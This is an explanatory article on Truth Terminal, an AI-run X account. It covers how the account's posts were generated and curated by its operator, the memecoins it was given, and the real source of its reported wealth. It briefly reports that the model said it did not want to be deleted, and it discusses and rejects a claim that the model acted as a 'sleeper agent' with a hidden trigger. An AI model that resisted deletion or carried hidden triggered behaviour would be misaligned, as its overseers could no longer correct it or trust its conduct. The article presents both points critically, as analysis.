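# Autonomous AI social media accounts that built followings: Truth Terminal and its successors

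## What it means for an AI to run an account

Truth Terminal is an account on the social network X whose posts come from a language model set up by the researcher Andy Ayrey. In October 2024, an anonymous stranger created a joke cryptocurrency inspired by those posts, and the account endorsed it. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) records that traders pushed the coin's market value past $500 million in little more than a week. The value later passed $1 billion.

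Some people consider Truth Terminal the first AI millionaire, according to *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, an interview by the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. In the interview, Ayrey was unsure whether the "agent" was the model, the ideas that spread from it, or the bot on X, for which he chooses among alternative continuations of the text.

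An AI-run account is a social media account for which a language model writes the posts, regardless of who approves or publishes them. The operator is the person or company that sets the account up and can change or stop it. An account still counts as AI-run if the operator does nearly everything except write the posts.

### From prompt to post

A language model is a program that takes text, called the prompt, and computes the probability of each possible next word fragment. Software draws one fragment at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again, repeating this until the post is complete. Engineers call these fragments tokens, but they are unrelated to the cryptocurrency tokens described below. For a social media account, the prompt typically contains a description of the character, some recent posts or replies, and a request for the next post.

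Because the draws are random, the same prompt yields different drafts. A setting called temperature controls how different they are. If the model gives one fragment r times the probability of another, then at temperature T the software draws it r^(1/T) times as often. A fragment four times as probable as another is drawn four times as often at T = 1, sixteen times as often at T = 0.5 and twice as often at T = 2. At low temperatures the drafts are safe and nearly identical, and as the temperature rises they become more varied and eventually nonsensical.

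A person or another program still has to publish a draft, and the choice of draft can matter as much as the model. Suppose one draft in twenty is funny. An account that publishes every draft unread is funny 5% of the time. An operator who reads twenty drafts before each post has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of finding at least one funny draft, and one who reads fifty has about a 92% chance. Followers of the choosier operator will think the model is much wittier, even though it is the same model. Operators have even more choice if they pick between continuations partway through a text, since four options at each of five points make 4^5, or 1,024, possible texts. Curation is this kind of human choice over which drafts appear, what the model reads and whom it answers.

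An operator can also change the model itself. Developers first train a model on an enormous body of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers until it predicts that text well. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of texts, such as one person's chat logs. This makes the model more likely to write like those texts, which changes its style and behaviour even when the prompt does not ask for it. Whoever picks the texts therefore strongly influences the posts, even without editing them. Truth Terminal uses a fine-tuned version of Llama 70B, an openly available model.

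A model becomes part of an agent when software lets it take actions, such as posting or paying, over many steps. The software usually runs in a loop. It sends the model a prompt containing a goal, a list of permitted actions and a record of recent events. The model returns text that names one of those actions, such as "post", and includes the wording to be posted. The software carries out the action, adds the result to the next prompt and starts again. Adding a person to this loop or removing one takes very little code, because the software either acts at once or waits for somebody to click "approve".

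### The seven control steps

Engineers graded the autonomy of machines long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Feng and colleagues proposed a five-level scale for AI agents based on what the user still does. At the first level, the user directs every action. At the second, the user and agent plan together. At the third, the agent leads and consults the user, and at the fourth, it asks only for approval of risky actions. At the fifth, the user can only watch the activity logs and press an emergency off switch. Most agents in use are not fully autonomous, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such definitions.

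A single level of autonomy works well enough for describing a coding assistant with one user and one job. It suits a social media account less well, because an operator may let the model do all the writing but closely control the money. Asking who makes each of seven decisions, called the control steps, is more informative.

Old Barnacle, an invented account, posts gloomy sayings about the sea. Its owner could run it mostly by hand or mostly with software.

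| Control step | Ana's way | Ben's way |
|---|---|---|
| Setting its character | Ana rewrites the description every week | Ben writes a description once, and the model revises it from then on |
| Choosing what it reads | Ana pastes in a news item or a promising reply | Software feeds in all replies and the day's trending topics |
| Drafting | The model writes thirty drafts | The model writes one draft |
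| Picking among drafts | Ana reads all thirty and keeps one | Nobody picks, since there is only one |
| Publishing | Ana posts it when she thinks people are looking | Software posts it at once |
| Holding the money | Ana keeps the secret key to the account's funds | The agent's software keeps the key |
| Deciding how to spend it | Ana decides | The model names a payment and the software makes it |

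Suppose Old Barnacle posts, "The tide has never once returned a phone call." If Ana runs the account, she found a story about cancelled ferries, asked the AI for thirty drafts, chose one and waited until after dinner to post it. If Ben runs it, the AI wrote and posted the line while he was asleep. Followers see the same post either way, and both versions are AI-run accounts.

Even Ben's version involves people. He wrote the original character, pays for the computing, and can switch the whole thing off. Strangers also influence it, because their replies go into the prompt.

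Even closely related steps can be controlled separately. An operator may let software choose the draft and keep only a veto over publishing. An operator may also hold the key to the money and spend it by following the model's posts, but still be able to refuse. A formal right to intervene doesn't show that anyone used it. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless approvals" among the open problems for agents that ask permission, and an operator who approves two hundred drafts a day without scrutiny controls publishing in name only. The following sections use the seven steps to compare real accounts, covering what operators could have done and, where possible, what they did.

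### What readers can tell from the posts

Horse_ebooks, an account that appeared on Twitter (renamed X in 2023) in August 2010, was a real case of the Old Barnacle problem. It belonged to Alexei Kouznetsov, a Russian web developer, whose program posted random scraps of e-books and occasional links to a site that sold them. The program used no language model, but readers found the scraps funny and sometimes wise, and wrote poems and fan fiction about the account.

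In September 2011 Jacob Bakkila and Thomas Bender bought Horse_ebooks as part of an art project. According to *The Moral Act of Attributing Agency to Nonhumans*, an article in the rhetoric journal *Present Tense*, Bakkila stopped using the program and posted by hand, searching the internet for half-sentences that sounded like the bot and keeping odd hours to match its schedule. He had been doing this for five months when the journalist Adrian Chen tracked down Kouznetsov and reported in *Gawker*, in February 2012, that the account was a spambot. "Everything happens so much", one of the posts that the article cites, dates from June 2012, nine months into Bakkila's tenure. The account's following grew from 40,000 to 200,000 before Susan Orlean revealed in *The New Yorker* on 24 September 2013 that a person was writing the posts.

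One clue came on 14 September 2011, when the label beneath the posts changed from "via Horse ebooks", the name of a custom program, to "via web", which meant that someone was entering them on Twitter's own site. The posts also became more reliably funny, as Popular Science's *Famous Twitter Spambot Horse_ebooks Is Actually A BuzzFeeᴅ Employee* noted on the day of the revelation. Followers noticed both changes. Some guessed that the creator had taken over from his program, others that he had adjusted it, and Metro recalled that not everyone had believed *Gawker*'s finding. Attentive readers could tell from the writing that something had changed but not what, and the best clue was the label, which was not part of the text.

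This is a single case of a person imitating a crude program. But language models write far more fluently than Kouznetsov's software did, so the posts should be even weaker evidence of who is behind them. Information about the control steps has to come mainly from elsewhere, such as operators' own statements, financial records or technical logs.

Many followers were angry or grieving. One announced that the account was "dead to me", and another joked months later about having to relearn how to trust. The *Present Tense* article argues that they had wanted to believe in a bot, and that the words meant less to them coming from a human author. An operator whose audience prefers a machine has a reason to play down their own part.

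Virtual influencers differ from AI-run accounts, although people often discuss the two together. The best known is Lil Miquela, a computer-generated young woman whom the Los Angeles company Brud introduced on Instagram in 2016. Her face is artificial, but a human team writes her posts and manages her business, so people control all seven steps, including drafting. If such a team had a language model write the captions, the character would become an AI-run account, quite possibly without any visible change.

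### Memecoins, wallets and market capitalisation

Much of the money around AI-run accounts has come through memecoins. A memecoin is a cryptocurrency based on a joke or trend, and its price depends almost entirely on attention. It usually gives its owner no share in a business and no income. Its units, called tokens, are entries on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain.

A wallet is an address on that ledger. Whoever has the wallet's secret key can move the tokens in it, and the ledger does not record whether the key-holder is a person, a company or a program. Anyone can look up what a wallet contains. On most blockchains anyone can also send tokens to it without the owner's permission, so a token in a wallet is not evidence that the owner bought it, wanted it or knew about it. Promoters constantly send tokens to famous people to make them look like backers and give them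 a reason to want the price to rise. By early February 2025 people had sent more than 700 copycat and spam coins to Donald Trump's wallet, apparently to suggest that he endorsed them.

Making a memecoin takes almost no skill. Pump.fun, a website that opened in January 2024, lets users create coins on the Solana blockchain. A user connects a wallet, uploads a picture, chooses a name and ticker symbol, and pays less than $2. Trading can begin within a minute. The creator needs no permission to name a coin after a person, account or animal. By January 2025 users had launched more than six million coins there, and the great majority never attracted enough buyers to reach larger exchanges.

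A new coin has no established market, so pump.fun sets its price with a formula called a bonding curve, which *Resisting Manipulative Bots in Meme Coin Copy Trading* (2026) describes. The price rises at an increasing rate as buyers take tokens from the pool, so later buyers get fewer tokens for each unit of SOL, Solana's own currency. Traders also pay a 1% fee. Each trade briefly puts the coin's name on the site's front page, so buying a coin also advertises it. The site shows every transaction, how concentrated the holdings are and which wallet created the coin, though a wallet address does not reveal its owner's name.

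Reports of a coin's success usually give its market capitalisation, which is the last traded price multiplied by the number of tokens. Suppose a coin has one billion tokens and the latest buyer paid a tenth of a cent for each. Its market capitalisation is $1 million. If the next buyer pays a fifth of a cent per token, the figure doubles to $2 million, even if that buyer spends only $50. The headline value of a wallet comes from the same calculation. It overstates what the owner of a large holding could collect, because selling in bulk drives the price down.

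## How Truth Terminal was built and who chose its posts

Most of what outsiders know about how Truth Terminal worked comes from Andy Ayrey, the New Zealand designer who built and ran it. He came to hold some of the coin the account promoted, so he stood to gain if buyers believed a machine was acting alone. He has admitted to filtering and selecting, which goes against that interest, so those admissions deserve more trust than his statements that make the project sound impressive. Readers can partly check his statements against the public conversation logs and the dates of the posts on X.

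### The Infinite Backrooms

Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, then its most capable model, in March 2024. According to a 2025 article by Blake Dodge in the newsletter Pirate Wires, Ayrey began talking to the model through Anthropic's developer interface. He brought up sex, consciousness or disappearing into the void, then gently pushed the model to go further, and its replies grew stranger. To free up his evenings, he had two copies of the model talk to each other instead.

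In a set-up like this, a script passes each model's reply to the other as its next message. Ayrey prompted one copy with ideas about self-awareness and instructed the other to act as a computer, so the exchanges read like commands typed into a text-only machine. According to *Truth Terminal*, a reconstruction of events on the forum LessWrong, the script invited the models to explore their dreams and described the setting as safe. It offered the keyboard shortcut Ctrl+C as a "safeword" and promised that Ayrey would step in if things became dangerous, but he never did. He also raised the temperature, a setting that made unlikely words more common.

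The project's strange output came from an ordinary commercial Claude model that Ayrey gave long, unusual instructions. Several descriptions call the model "modified" or "liberated", which suggests that he retrained it. The LessWrong reconstruction originally said he had, but a correction on the page explains that he only prompted it, partly with text that other copies of Claude had written.

Ayrey first posted about the results on 17 March. Two days later he opened a website, the Infinite Backrooms, where the conversations continued without end. They eventually numbered about 9,000. Ayrey told Pirate Wires that in about a third of them, the models converged on ideas from Hinduism, Taoism and Buddhism. Sometimes the models wrote about dissolving into the void, or tried to "fuse" and finish each other's sentences.

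A conversation between two copies of one model tends to exaggerate the model's leanings. If one copy's reply is slightly mystical, it becomes part of the other copy's prompt, and the most likely continuation is slightly more mystical. A human partner would eventually change the subject. Anthropic's later technical report on Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, discussed in Stuff's *AI models might be drawn to spiritual bliss* (2025), describes the same drift towards spiritual themes in conversations between copies of Claude. That makes Ayrey's description of the Backrooms easier to believe, although nobody has published an independent count.

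### The mock religion and the paper

Goatse is a shock image from the early internet that shows a man stretching his anus open. People used to trick each other into looking at it. In one Backrooms conversation, the two models wrote the "Goatse Gospels", scripture for a religion devoted to the image, in which understanding it brings insight into the nature of existence. Ayrey recalled thinking that it was "actually quite a sticky meme".

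According to the LessWrong reconstruction, he picked out a few conversations that interested him, including the ones about goatse. He then used another copy of Claude, which had taken no part in them, to help him write a paper. The paper, "When AIs Play God(se): The Emergent Heresies of LLMtheism", appeared on 20 April 2024. Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel*, a timeline in a cryptocurrency newsletter, lists the authors' affiliation as the "Department of Divine Shitposting" at the "University of Unbridled Speculation".

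The paper uses the word "LLMtheism" for religions that language models generate, and its case study is the Goatse Gospels. *Is an AI that developed its own meme-based religion...*, an October 2024 Daily Dot article by Marlon Ettinger, summarises the serious claim behind the paper's jokes. Ayrey argued that models now write so coherently and creatively that their religious ideas might "break human cognitive and cultural constraints". He expected models to reach world-changing concepts far faster than people had arrived at, say, utilitarianism.

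The scripture is weak support for this. It combines a decades-old meme with the vocabulary of Gnosticism, an ancient religious movement that sought salvation through secret knowledge. "I Am That I Am" comes from the Book of Exodus, and the line about the world ending not with a bang is T. S. Eliot's. The combination may well have been new, but its parts all came from human culture. According to Dodge, Ayrey thinks most new ideas are recombinations of old ones, and he values language models because they can produce so many.

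The models wrote the goatse religion, but it mattered because Ayrey picked that conversation out of thousands, wrote a paper about it and, by the LessWrong account, included the paper in the training data for his next model. When that model later posted about goatse for weeks, many readers thought an AI had discovered a meme and become obsessed with it. Know Your Meme's *Truth Terminal* (2024) attributes the obsession to Ayrey putting the model into the Backrooms with the two Claudes. Those conversations did take place, but a model trained on a paper about goatse could have picked up the subject without them.

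### A clone of Ayrey, with a mistake in it

Ayrey then set out to build a copy of himself that could talk to Claude forever. He fine-tuned Meta's Llama 70B on his past conversations with Claude, training it to continue a chat as he would.

He wanted the clone to be earnest, curious and reflective. But by his own account, he "fucked up the code" that selected the training examples, and most of them ended up being moments when he had said something that made Claude refuse. In one, he had asked for memes that combined goatse with the Minions.

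A small error can do this. Suppose that one conversation in twenty contains a refused request. If the code copies each of those conversations into the training set twenty times and every other conversation once, the conversations with refusals make up 20 of every 39 examples, or 51%. Ayrey wanted the clone to write his side of the conversation, so it presumably learned the needling that came before the refusals, not the refusals themselves. Dodge describes the result as a nihilistic, attention-seeking, teenage version of Ayrey, who had grown up on the web forums of the early 2000s.

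In the interview with CIP, Ayrey recalled that on its first run the clone also wrote that it did not want to be deleted and that it felt sad when he switched it off after playing with it. He found this unsettling and, according to Dodge, put the model on X to let it argue for itself in public. But he had trained it on long conversations with Claude that often turned to machine consciousness, so such statements were to be expected. His own statements about what the model wanted are partly a performance, and he has been fairly open about that. In a podcast interview, he described his role as playing a gullible researcher whom the model talks into doing its bidding.

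Descriptions of the training data differ. Ayrey told CIP that it was "maybe 500 megabytes", while the LessWrong reconstruction gives "approximately 500" of the most bizarre Backrooms discussions, plus the paper. The two figures can hardly describe the same files. Five hundred megabytes of plain English is more than 80 million words, so 500 discussions would have to average over 160,000 words each, about as much as Claude 3 Opus could read at once. Spread over 9,000 conversations, the same amount comes to about 9,000 words each, which is a believable length. Perhaps people retelling the story attached the number 500 to the wrong unit, or perhaps the discussions were only part of the data. Either way, Ayrey assembled the collection and had written a good deal of it himself.

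### Which Llama, and when

The reports also disagree about which model Truth Terminal used. CIP describes it as Llama 70B, a version with 70 billion parameters, and the LessWrong reconstruction specifies Llama 3.1. Know Your Meme's picture captions list Claude 3, apparently confusing the account with the Backrooms.

Truth Terminal published its first post, "hello I am online and ready to dispense truths", on 17 June 2024. Meta did not release Llama 3.1 until 23 July, so an earlier Llama model must have written it. That model was most likely Llama 3 70B, which Meta had released in April, although Llama 2 also had a 70B version. If the account was running on Llama 3.1 by the end of the year, Ayrey replaced the model after the account launched. Followers would have seen one continuous character, but some of the posts that made it famous would have come from a different model than its first posts.

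Truth Terminal was already posting on X in June, so Dodge's article cannot be right that Ayrey woke up with the idea for the clone one July morning and gave it an X account that month. According to the LessWrong reconstruction, the model had been talking to other chatbots on a Discord server before it began posting on X. Burt Helm of The Information also puts the release in the spring.

Ayrey or his interviewer seems to have made this mistake by remembering the week when people noticed the account as the week when it began. According to the article, the account gained 8,000 followers in its first week and, in that same week, negotiated with the investor Marc Andreessen, who gave it $50,000 in bitcoin. But the exchange with Andreessen took place on 8 and 9 July, three weeks after the first post. In a Backrooms conversation from just after the grant, Truth Terminal wrote that it had 8,500 followers.

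### How a post came about

Truth Terminal's prompt resembles the screen of a text-only computer. *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent Millionaire* (2024), by the philosopher Seth Lazar, says the prompt contains a limited selection of other people's posts, including some replies and private messages. Ayrey also gave the model access to its own earlier posts and conversations. Language models retain nothing from one run to the next unless software puts it back into the prompt, so these records kept the character consistent.

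Ayrey's software, World Interface, presents the model with a simulated terminal, where it acts by writing commands. To post, the model writes "twitter post" followed by the text in quotation marks, and it can add an image's URL. The LessWrong reconstruction reproduces the log behind an October 2024 post in which the model described a nightmare about being a machine learning model stuck in a loop and ended, "I am very grateful to be human."

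Just above that command in the log is a warning in capital letters that the model sometimes gets stuck on one train of thought. The warning includes an instruction to always return to Twitter and the words "twitter post is your friend". Whoever wrote them, these lines help explain why the account posted so persistently, and perhaps also why it wrote about being stuck in a loop.

Besides accepting or rejecting the finished text, Ayrey steers it as the model writes. "I select branches on this," he told CIP, adding that he creates completions and works his way "down into branches of novelty". Someone who branches a text leaves all the wording to the model, but can have it write several continuations from the same point, keep the best, cut it off where it becomes dull and ask for new endings. Ayrey did not say how often he did this, or whether he did it for short replies as well as longer posts.

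The operator's choices also affect what the model drafts later. Suppose a model's drafts are half about goatse and half about forests, and its operator likes the goatse jokes and posts only those. The post history in the next prompt then contains only goatse jokes, and because the model continues patterns in its prompt, it drafts fewer posts about forests. After a few weeks the operator may hardly need to choose, and the obsession looks like the model's own even though nobody has retrained it.

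Between 17 June and 4 July, Truth Terminal posted nothing about goats or goatse. On 5 July it announced that it was switching its main source of information from X to a board on 4chan, an anonymous forum known for shock humour. On the night of 7 to 8 July, a user asked the account a question containing the phrase "deep shitposts". About three hours later the account replied with its first mention of goatse, and it has promoted the "Goatse Singularity" ever since.

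The LessWrong reconstruction interprets this as the behaviour of a sleeper agent, a model that acts normally until a trigger activates a hidden tendency. The term comes from experiments in which researchers trained models to respond to a chosen trigger and then tested them with and without it, which nobody has done with Truth Terminal. A simpler explanation is that the model had goatse in its training data, a crude question made the subject more likely to come up, and each post about it made another more likely. The lack of goatse posts before July is also weak evidence about the model, because it covers only what the account published. The model may have drafted goatse jokes from the first day, and Ayrey may have left them out.

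### What people were told about Ayrey's role

In mid-July 2024, four weeks after Truth Terminal's first post, Ayrey wrote on X that "there's no unsupervised posting yet", according to Know Your Meme. Decrypt, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that a human handler approved the account's posts and chose its conversations.

Bolder descriptions of the account spread in October, while the price of Goatseus Maximus (GOAT), the coin it had endorsed, was climbing. On 22 October, Andreessen and his business partner, Horowitz, introduced their podcast episode *Truth Terminal* (2024) by calling the account "an autonomous chatbot" that generates its content "independently". On 25 October, The Block's *AI memecoins endorsed by the Truth Terminal chatbot see double-digit price drop* (2024) described it as capable of posting "autonomously without human intervention", but gave no source.

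Others described the bot's autonomy more carefully. On 20 October an anonymous X user proposed a Community Note, a correction that can appear beneath a post if enough other users rate it helpful. The user described the bot as "semi-autonomous" and its content as "curated and posted by its human creator" (Birdwatch Archive, 2024), citing Decrypt and Know Your Meme but adding no new evidence. Lazar, writing on the same day as The Block, reported Ayrey's position that the model could post freely, but that he filtered out racism, left the sexual content in and selected which posts it would reply to.

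Two Blockworks newsletters differ on how independently the bot acted. *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* called its endorsement of GOAT an "apparently independent choice", while the timeline in *Preaching the Goatse gospel* states that Ayrey approved the posts. The second newsletter's writer also wondered why the bot had gravitated towards Andreessen when hundreds of people were competing for its attention, and guessed that Ayrey had nudged it. An operator who selects which posts get a reply could easily have done so. According to the LessWrong reconstruction, Ayrey publicly asked the account whether it supported the coin and it said yes twelve minutes later, so the endorsement was not entirely independent.

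Of Ayrey's statements about his role, the one in Ettinger's article describes the least involvement. He said that he had the log-in details for the X account but did not post to it, and that he had deleted only two posts, both of which contained the goatse image. This may be inconsistent with his approving every post.

The two claims are compatible. An operator who reviews drafts before they go out will rarely need to delete posts, so two deletions in four months could reflect either strict review or little intervention. "I don't post" could likewise mean that he never wrote posts himself, while the software waited for his approval before publishing the model's. In the same month, he told followers in a question-and-answer session that he was monitoring the account in real time to reinforce its learning.

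The Block's wording is harder to defend. Ayrey had said in July 2024 that no unsupervised posting was happening, and none of his statements from that October announce a change. In 2025 he mentioned to Dodge "some of the stuff that I don't let Truth Terminal tweet". The BBC reported in October 2025 that the account could not post without him. His "yet" in July 2024 suggests that he once planned to let it post on its own, but over a year later he apparently had not done so.

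### The spelling errors

Around 19 October 2024, shortly after the endorsement, some people in the cryptocurrency community noticed spelling errors in Truth Terminal's posts. They reasoned that a language model would not misspell words, so a person must be writing the posts. Lazar reports that the price of GOAT fell sharply as the suspicion spread.

Ayrey replied that the account "makes typoes because language models are fundamentally 'simulators'", which predict what comes next in a long string of text. He added that a base model, one without further training, would be far more chaotic.

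He was right about the models. A language model learns from text that people wrote, errors included, and gives every misspelling some probability. Commercial chatbots rarely make such errors because their developers train them further on polished answers. Ayrey had trained his model on informal chats, in which people seldom correct their typing.

An unpolished model can easily misspell something every day, as a hypothetical example shows. If the model gives the correct spelling of each word a probability of 99% and one misspelling 1%, a thirty-word post has a 26% chance (1 − 0.99^30) of containing at least one error. If the operator raises the temperature from 1 to 1.5, the odds in favour of the correct spelling fall from 99 to 1 to about 21 to 1, and the chance of an error in the post rises to about 75%. These figures are invented, since Ayrey has not published the account's settings.

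The spelling errors could not show whether a person or the model had written the posts, because people misspell words too, and someone impersonating a careless machine could add mistakes on purpose. The accusation also concerned only who drafted the posts, and the model's role was best supported at that step. The logs show it writing posts, and its odd style matches what Ayrey has described of its training. The evidence of human involvement was stronger at the other steps, and Ayrey had already publicly admitted to some of it. For a buyer who wanted to know whether the AI was acting alone, his July post was better evidence than the typing errors.

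### The seven control steps

| Control step | Who controlled it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Setting its character | Ayrey chose the training texts, and a coding mistake changed their proportions | Ayrey's account in Dodge |
| Choosing what it reads | Other users wrote much of the material; Ayrey selected which posts it answered and later filtered out some cryptocurrency messages | Lazar and Dodge |
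| Drafting | The model, with Ayrey choosing between continuations at least some of the time | Logs in *Truth Terminal*; Ayrey's words in CIP |
| Picking among drafts | Ayrey | His words in CIP |
| Publishing | Software, after Ayrey's approval | Ayrey's July 2024 post in Know Your Meme; Blockworks |
| Holding the money | Ayrey | Lazar |
| Deciding how to spend it | Ayrey, after consulting the model | Lazar |

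The model clearly led only one of the seven steps. Strangers had some influence through what they wrote to it. Ayrey told Pirate Wires that the account once posted about a coin because somebody had threatened to throw the AI into a bathtub with a microwave. If Ayrey was approving posts at the time, he approved that one, perhaps because he found it funny.

It is harder to establish how actively Ayrey used this control, because he has not said how many drafts he discarded and rejected drafts do not appear on X. It is also unclear whether he was equally strict throughout. He may have read every draft closely in June and approved posts in batches by October, when thousands of people were writing to the account, or he may have become more careful once large sums depended on it. Ettinger asked him about the project and got no answer. The Block reported that he planned to release a research paper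 and an artist statement explaining the mechanisms.

Ayrey's statements leave open how much he chose Truth Terminal's posts. He could have blocked one draft in twenty for racism and published the rest, or published only the funniest draft in twenty. A complete log of the drafts, with the time of each approval, would settle most of this question.

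## Where Truth Terminal's followers and money came from

Truth Terminal's money began as gifts. In July 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent it bitcoin worth about $50,000, and from October strangers sent it memecoins, a few of which rose enormously in price. Most of its later paper wealth came from 20 million units of the memecoin Fartcoin, which were together worth less than $100 at the lowest price on the day it received them.

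Outsiders can check much of this without relying on Ayrey. Journalists noted Truth Terminal's follower counts, price trackers recorded the coins' prices, and anyone can look up transfers on the blockchains.

### Followers

| Date | Followers | What came before | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| By early July 2024 | About 40 | Up to three weeks of posts | Ayrey's recollection |
| Mid-July 2024 | 8,500 | Andreessen's public exchange with the account, and his grant | A conversation log in Ettinger |
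| Mid-October 2024 | 63,400 | The launch of the GOAT coin and a viral post about it | Ettinger |
| 2025 | About 250,000 | The price peaks of GOAT and Fartcoin | Dodge |

The first jump in followers is the easiest to explain, because it came within days of Andreessen, a famous investor, bargaining with the account in public. The account had about 40 followers when he found it, by Ayrey's count, and Dodge likewise puts him among the first few dozen. The number then grew about two hundredfold, to 8,500. That figure comes from Truth Terminal itself. A language model cannot count followers, so the number must have been in its prompt or made up, but it fits the 8,000 that Dodge reports for the same period.

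Some of the next 55,000 followers may have arrived before the GOAT coin existed, since there is no count between July and October. But the timing suggests the coin brought many of them. The account AISafetyMemes told the story in a post that went viral on 15 October, and Ettinger recorded the 63,400 followers that week.

The largest gain in absolute terms, nearly 190,000 followers, came after people could make money from the account's posts. Someone who owned GOAT had a reason to follow Truth Terminal even if they didn't enjoy reading it, because its next post might move the price. Lazar also describes swarms of bots on X that look for popular memes and promote new coins based on them. The later follower counts therefore include traders and probably bots as well as readers. The account had just under 250,000 followers in October 2025.

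### The Andreessen grant

The exchange began when Truth Terminal posted that it and Andreessen were discussing whether he would buy it and set it free. Andreessen asked whether it would accept a grant instead. According to Ettinger, the account replied with a budget that included a better processor, $10,000 to $15,000 for fine-tuning and $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security". It also asked for a stipend for its creator.

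Andreessen agreed and sent 0.86643115 bitcoin, at an implied price of about $57,700 per bitcoin. Whoever controlled the receiving wallet then moved most of the money through a series of other wallets. The blockchain records those transfers but not their purpose, which could have been to pay for computing, move the money to safer storage or sell the bitcoin. Ettinger could not tell whether the model had anything to do with the wallet.

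The grant did not pay for GOAT, although accounts often mention the two together. In a conversation log from just after the grant, Truth Terminal listed launching a token to raise $5 million among its goals, along with planting forests and writing fart jokes, but it never launched one. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz overstated the connection when they wrote that the money sparked the bot's ambition to launch a token, "eventually leading to" the coin.

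### How a stranger's coin made the account a millionaire

In October 2024 Truth Terminal posted about "a new species of goatse" called Goatseus Maximus and promised to keep writing about it until it existed. On 10 October an anonymous user of pump.fun made a coin with that name and the ticker GOAT. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* calls this an example of "hyperstition", the idea that a fiction can become real by spreading.

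Ayrey wrote the same day that neither he nor the bot had created the coin. The blockchain shows only the creator's wallet address, which neither confirms nor refutes his claim. A stranger who followed the account could have acted on the idea first, since the model had written about a token in July and, according to Lazar, Ayrey had signalled an intention to do something similar in August.

Another AI-run account, Fi, helped bring GOAT to Truth Terminal's attention. Lazar reports that traders had already launched a coin in Fi's honour, without much success. Fi then had an exchange with Truth Terminal, and an X user invited Truth Terminal to post a Solana wallet address so that people could send it GOAT. It replied with an address and received about 1.93 million tokens, or 0.19% of the supply.

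Truth Terminal could not have created its wallet by writing text alone, although Arkham (2024), a blockchain-analytics firm, describes this step as the model "creating a wallet". A Solana address is calculated from a secret key, and a language model cannot do that long calculation as it writes. Software or a person had to create the key and address together and then show the address to the model.

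Ayrey also sampled the model's answer repeatedly before he approved its endorsement of GOAT. If he was checking for consistency and the model endorsed the coin nearly every time, the endorsement reflected a stable tendency. If he was waiting for a yes, he was very likely to get one. A model that endorses a coin in one draft out of five has an 89% chance of doing so at least once in ten drafts (1 − 0.8^10). A count of the yes and no answers would distinguish the two cases.

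According to Ettinger, the price rose sharply after the account posted about the coin. The trackers' records show fairly completely what happened to the gift. CoinMarketCap's *Goatseus Maximus price* gives the lowest price on 10 October and the peak on 17 November. Delta's *Goatseus Maximus* (2026) gives the price for August 2026. The middle rows use the coin's market value from Ettinger and its price from Lazar.

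| Date | Price of one GOAT | Value of all GOAT | Value of 1.93 million GOAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 October 2024 | $0.0000195 | $19,500 | $38 |
| 15 October 2024 | About $0.15 | $150 million | $290,000 |
| 16 October 2024 | About $0.25 | $250 million | $480,000 |
| 20 October 2024 | $0.52 | $520 million | $1.0 million |
| 17 November 2024 | $1.36 | $1.36 billion | $2.6 million |
| 12 August 2026 | $0.0138 | $13.8 million | $27,000 |

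The last column matches what people reported at the time. A sceptic quoted by Ettinger put the wallet at $300,000 when the story went viral, and Ettinger found just under $500,000 in it on Wednesday of that week. According to Lazar, Truth Terminal became the first AI millionaire on 20 October, when the coin's price reached 52 cents. A single gift of the coin, valued at the latest price, therefore accounts for nearly all of Truth Terminal's reported wealth in its first ten days with the coin.

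Truth Terminal held about one in five hundred GOAT tokens. The viral post wrongly gave readers the impression that the AI was worth $150 million, which was the value of all GOAT tokens combined.

### Gifts with a motive

Once people knew the wallet's address, they sent it many tokens besides GOAT. Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal's largest holding*, written less than two weeks after the coin's launch, counted over 300 different tokens in the wallet, most of them with no real value. The newsletter compares the wallet to a billboard. Traders who looked up Truth Terminal's holdings would see the name of every coin people had sent, and the bot might post about one.

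Some fans found an outline for a memecoin called SCOOP in the old Infinite Backrooms logs, including a wish that a character named Tim should hold half of the supply. They created the coin and sent Truth Terminal half of the supply. According to Blockworks, those tokens were worth over $7 million one morning and $4.4 million later the same day. Truth Terminal's GOAT was then worth about $1.5 million, so the little-known SCOOP had become the largest holding in its wallet.

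Fartcoin launched on 18 October. Dodge writes that Truth Terminal's posts inspired this coin too, and someone sent the account 20 million tokens, 2% of the supply. CoinMarketCap's *Fartcoin price* lists that day's low, the lowest on record, as $0.0000047, which made the tokens worth $94 at that price.

Two months later, Truth Terminal's 20 million Fartcoin tokens were worth about $25 million, at a price of $1.24 each. McGrath (2024) reported in *Fortune* on 19 December that Fartcoin had passed $1 billion in market value and had nearly doubled in a week, while investors were selling off other memecoins. The price peaked on 19 January 2025, at $2.48 according to CoinGecko's *Fartcoin* and $2.61 according to CoinMarketCap. The figures differ because the trackers average prices from different exchanges. At the peak, the tokens were worth $50 million to $52 million on paper.

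Dodge presents Fartcoin as a case in which sending tokens to the bot worked. It may have helped, but hundreds of other coins used the same tactic and came to nothing. The gift cost promoters very little. If a new coin is worth $5,000 in total, giving away 2% of it costs $100 on paper, and the remaining 98% becomes valuable if the bot or its followers take notice. Truth Terminal could therefore get rich without doing anything clever, because promoters gave it hundreds of different coins and one of them became valuable.

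### Four different peaks

Published figures for the wallet's peak value include $37.5 million, $40 million, $50 million and $66 million. An article on the market-data site CryptoRank valued the portfolio at $43 million in January 2025.

Changes in Fartcoin's price can explain most of the differences. With 20 million tokens in the wallet, each ten-cent change in the price moved the total by $2 million. If Fartcoin made up the whole wallet, a total of $37.5 million would correspond to a price of $1.88, $40 million to $2.00, $43 million to $2.15 and $50 million to $2.50. The coin traded at all of these prices on its way to the peak, so several of the figures could be accurate for different days, with each writer treating the highest total seen so far as the peak.

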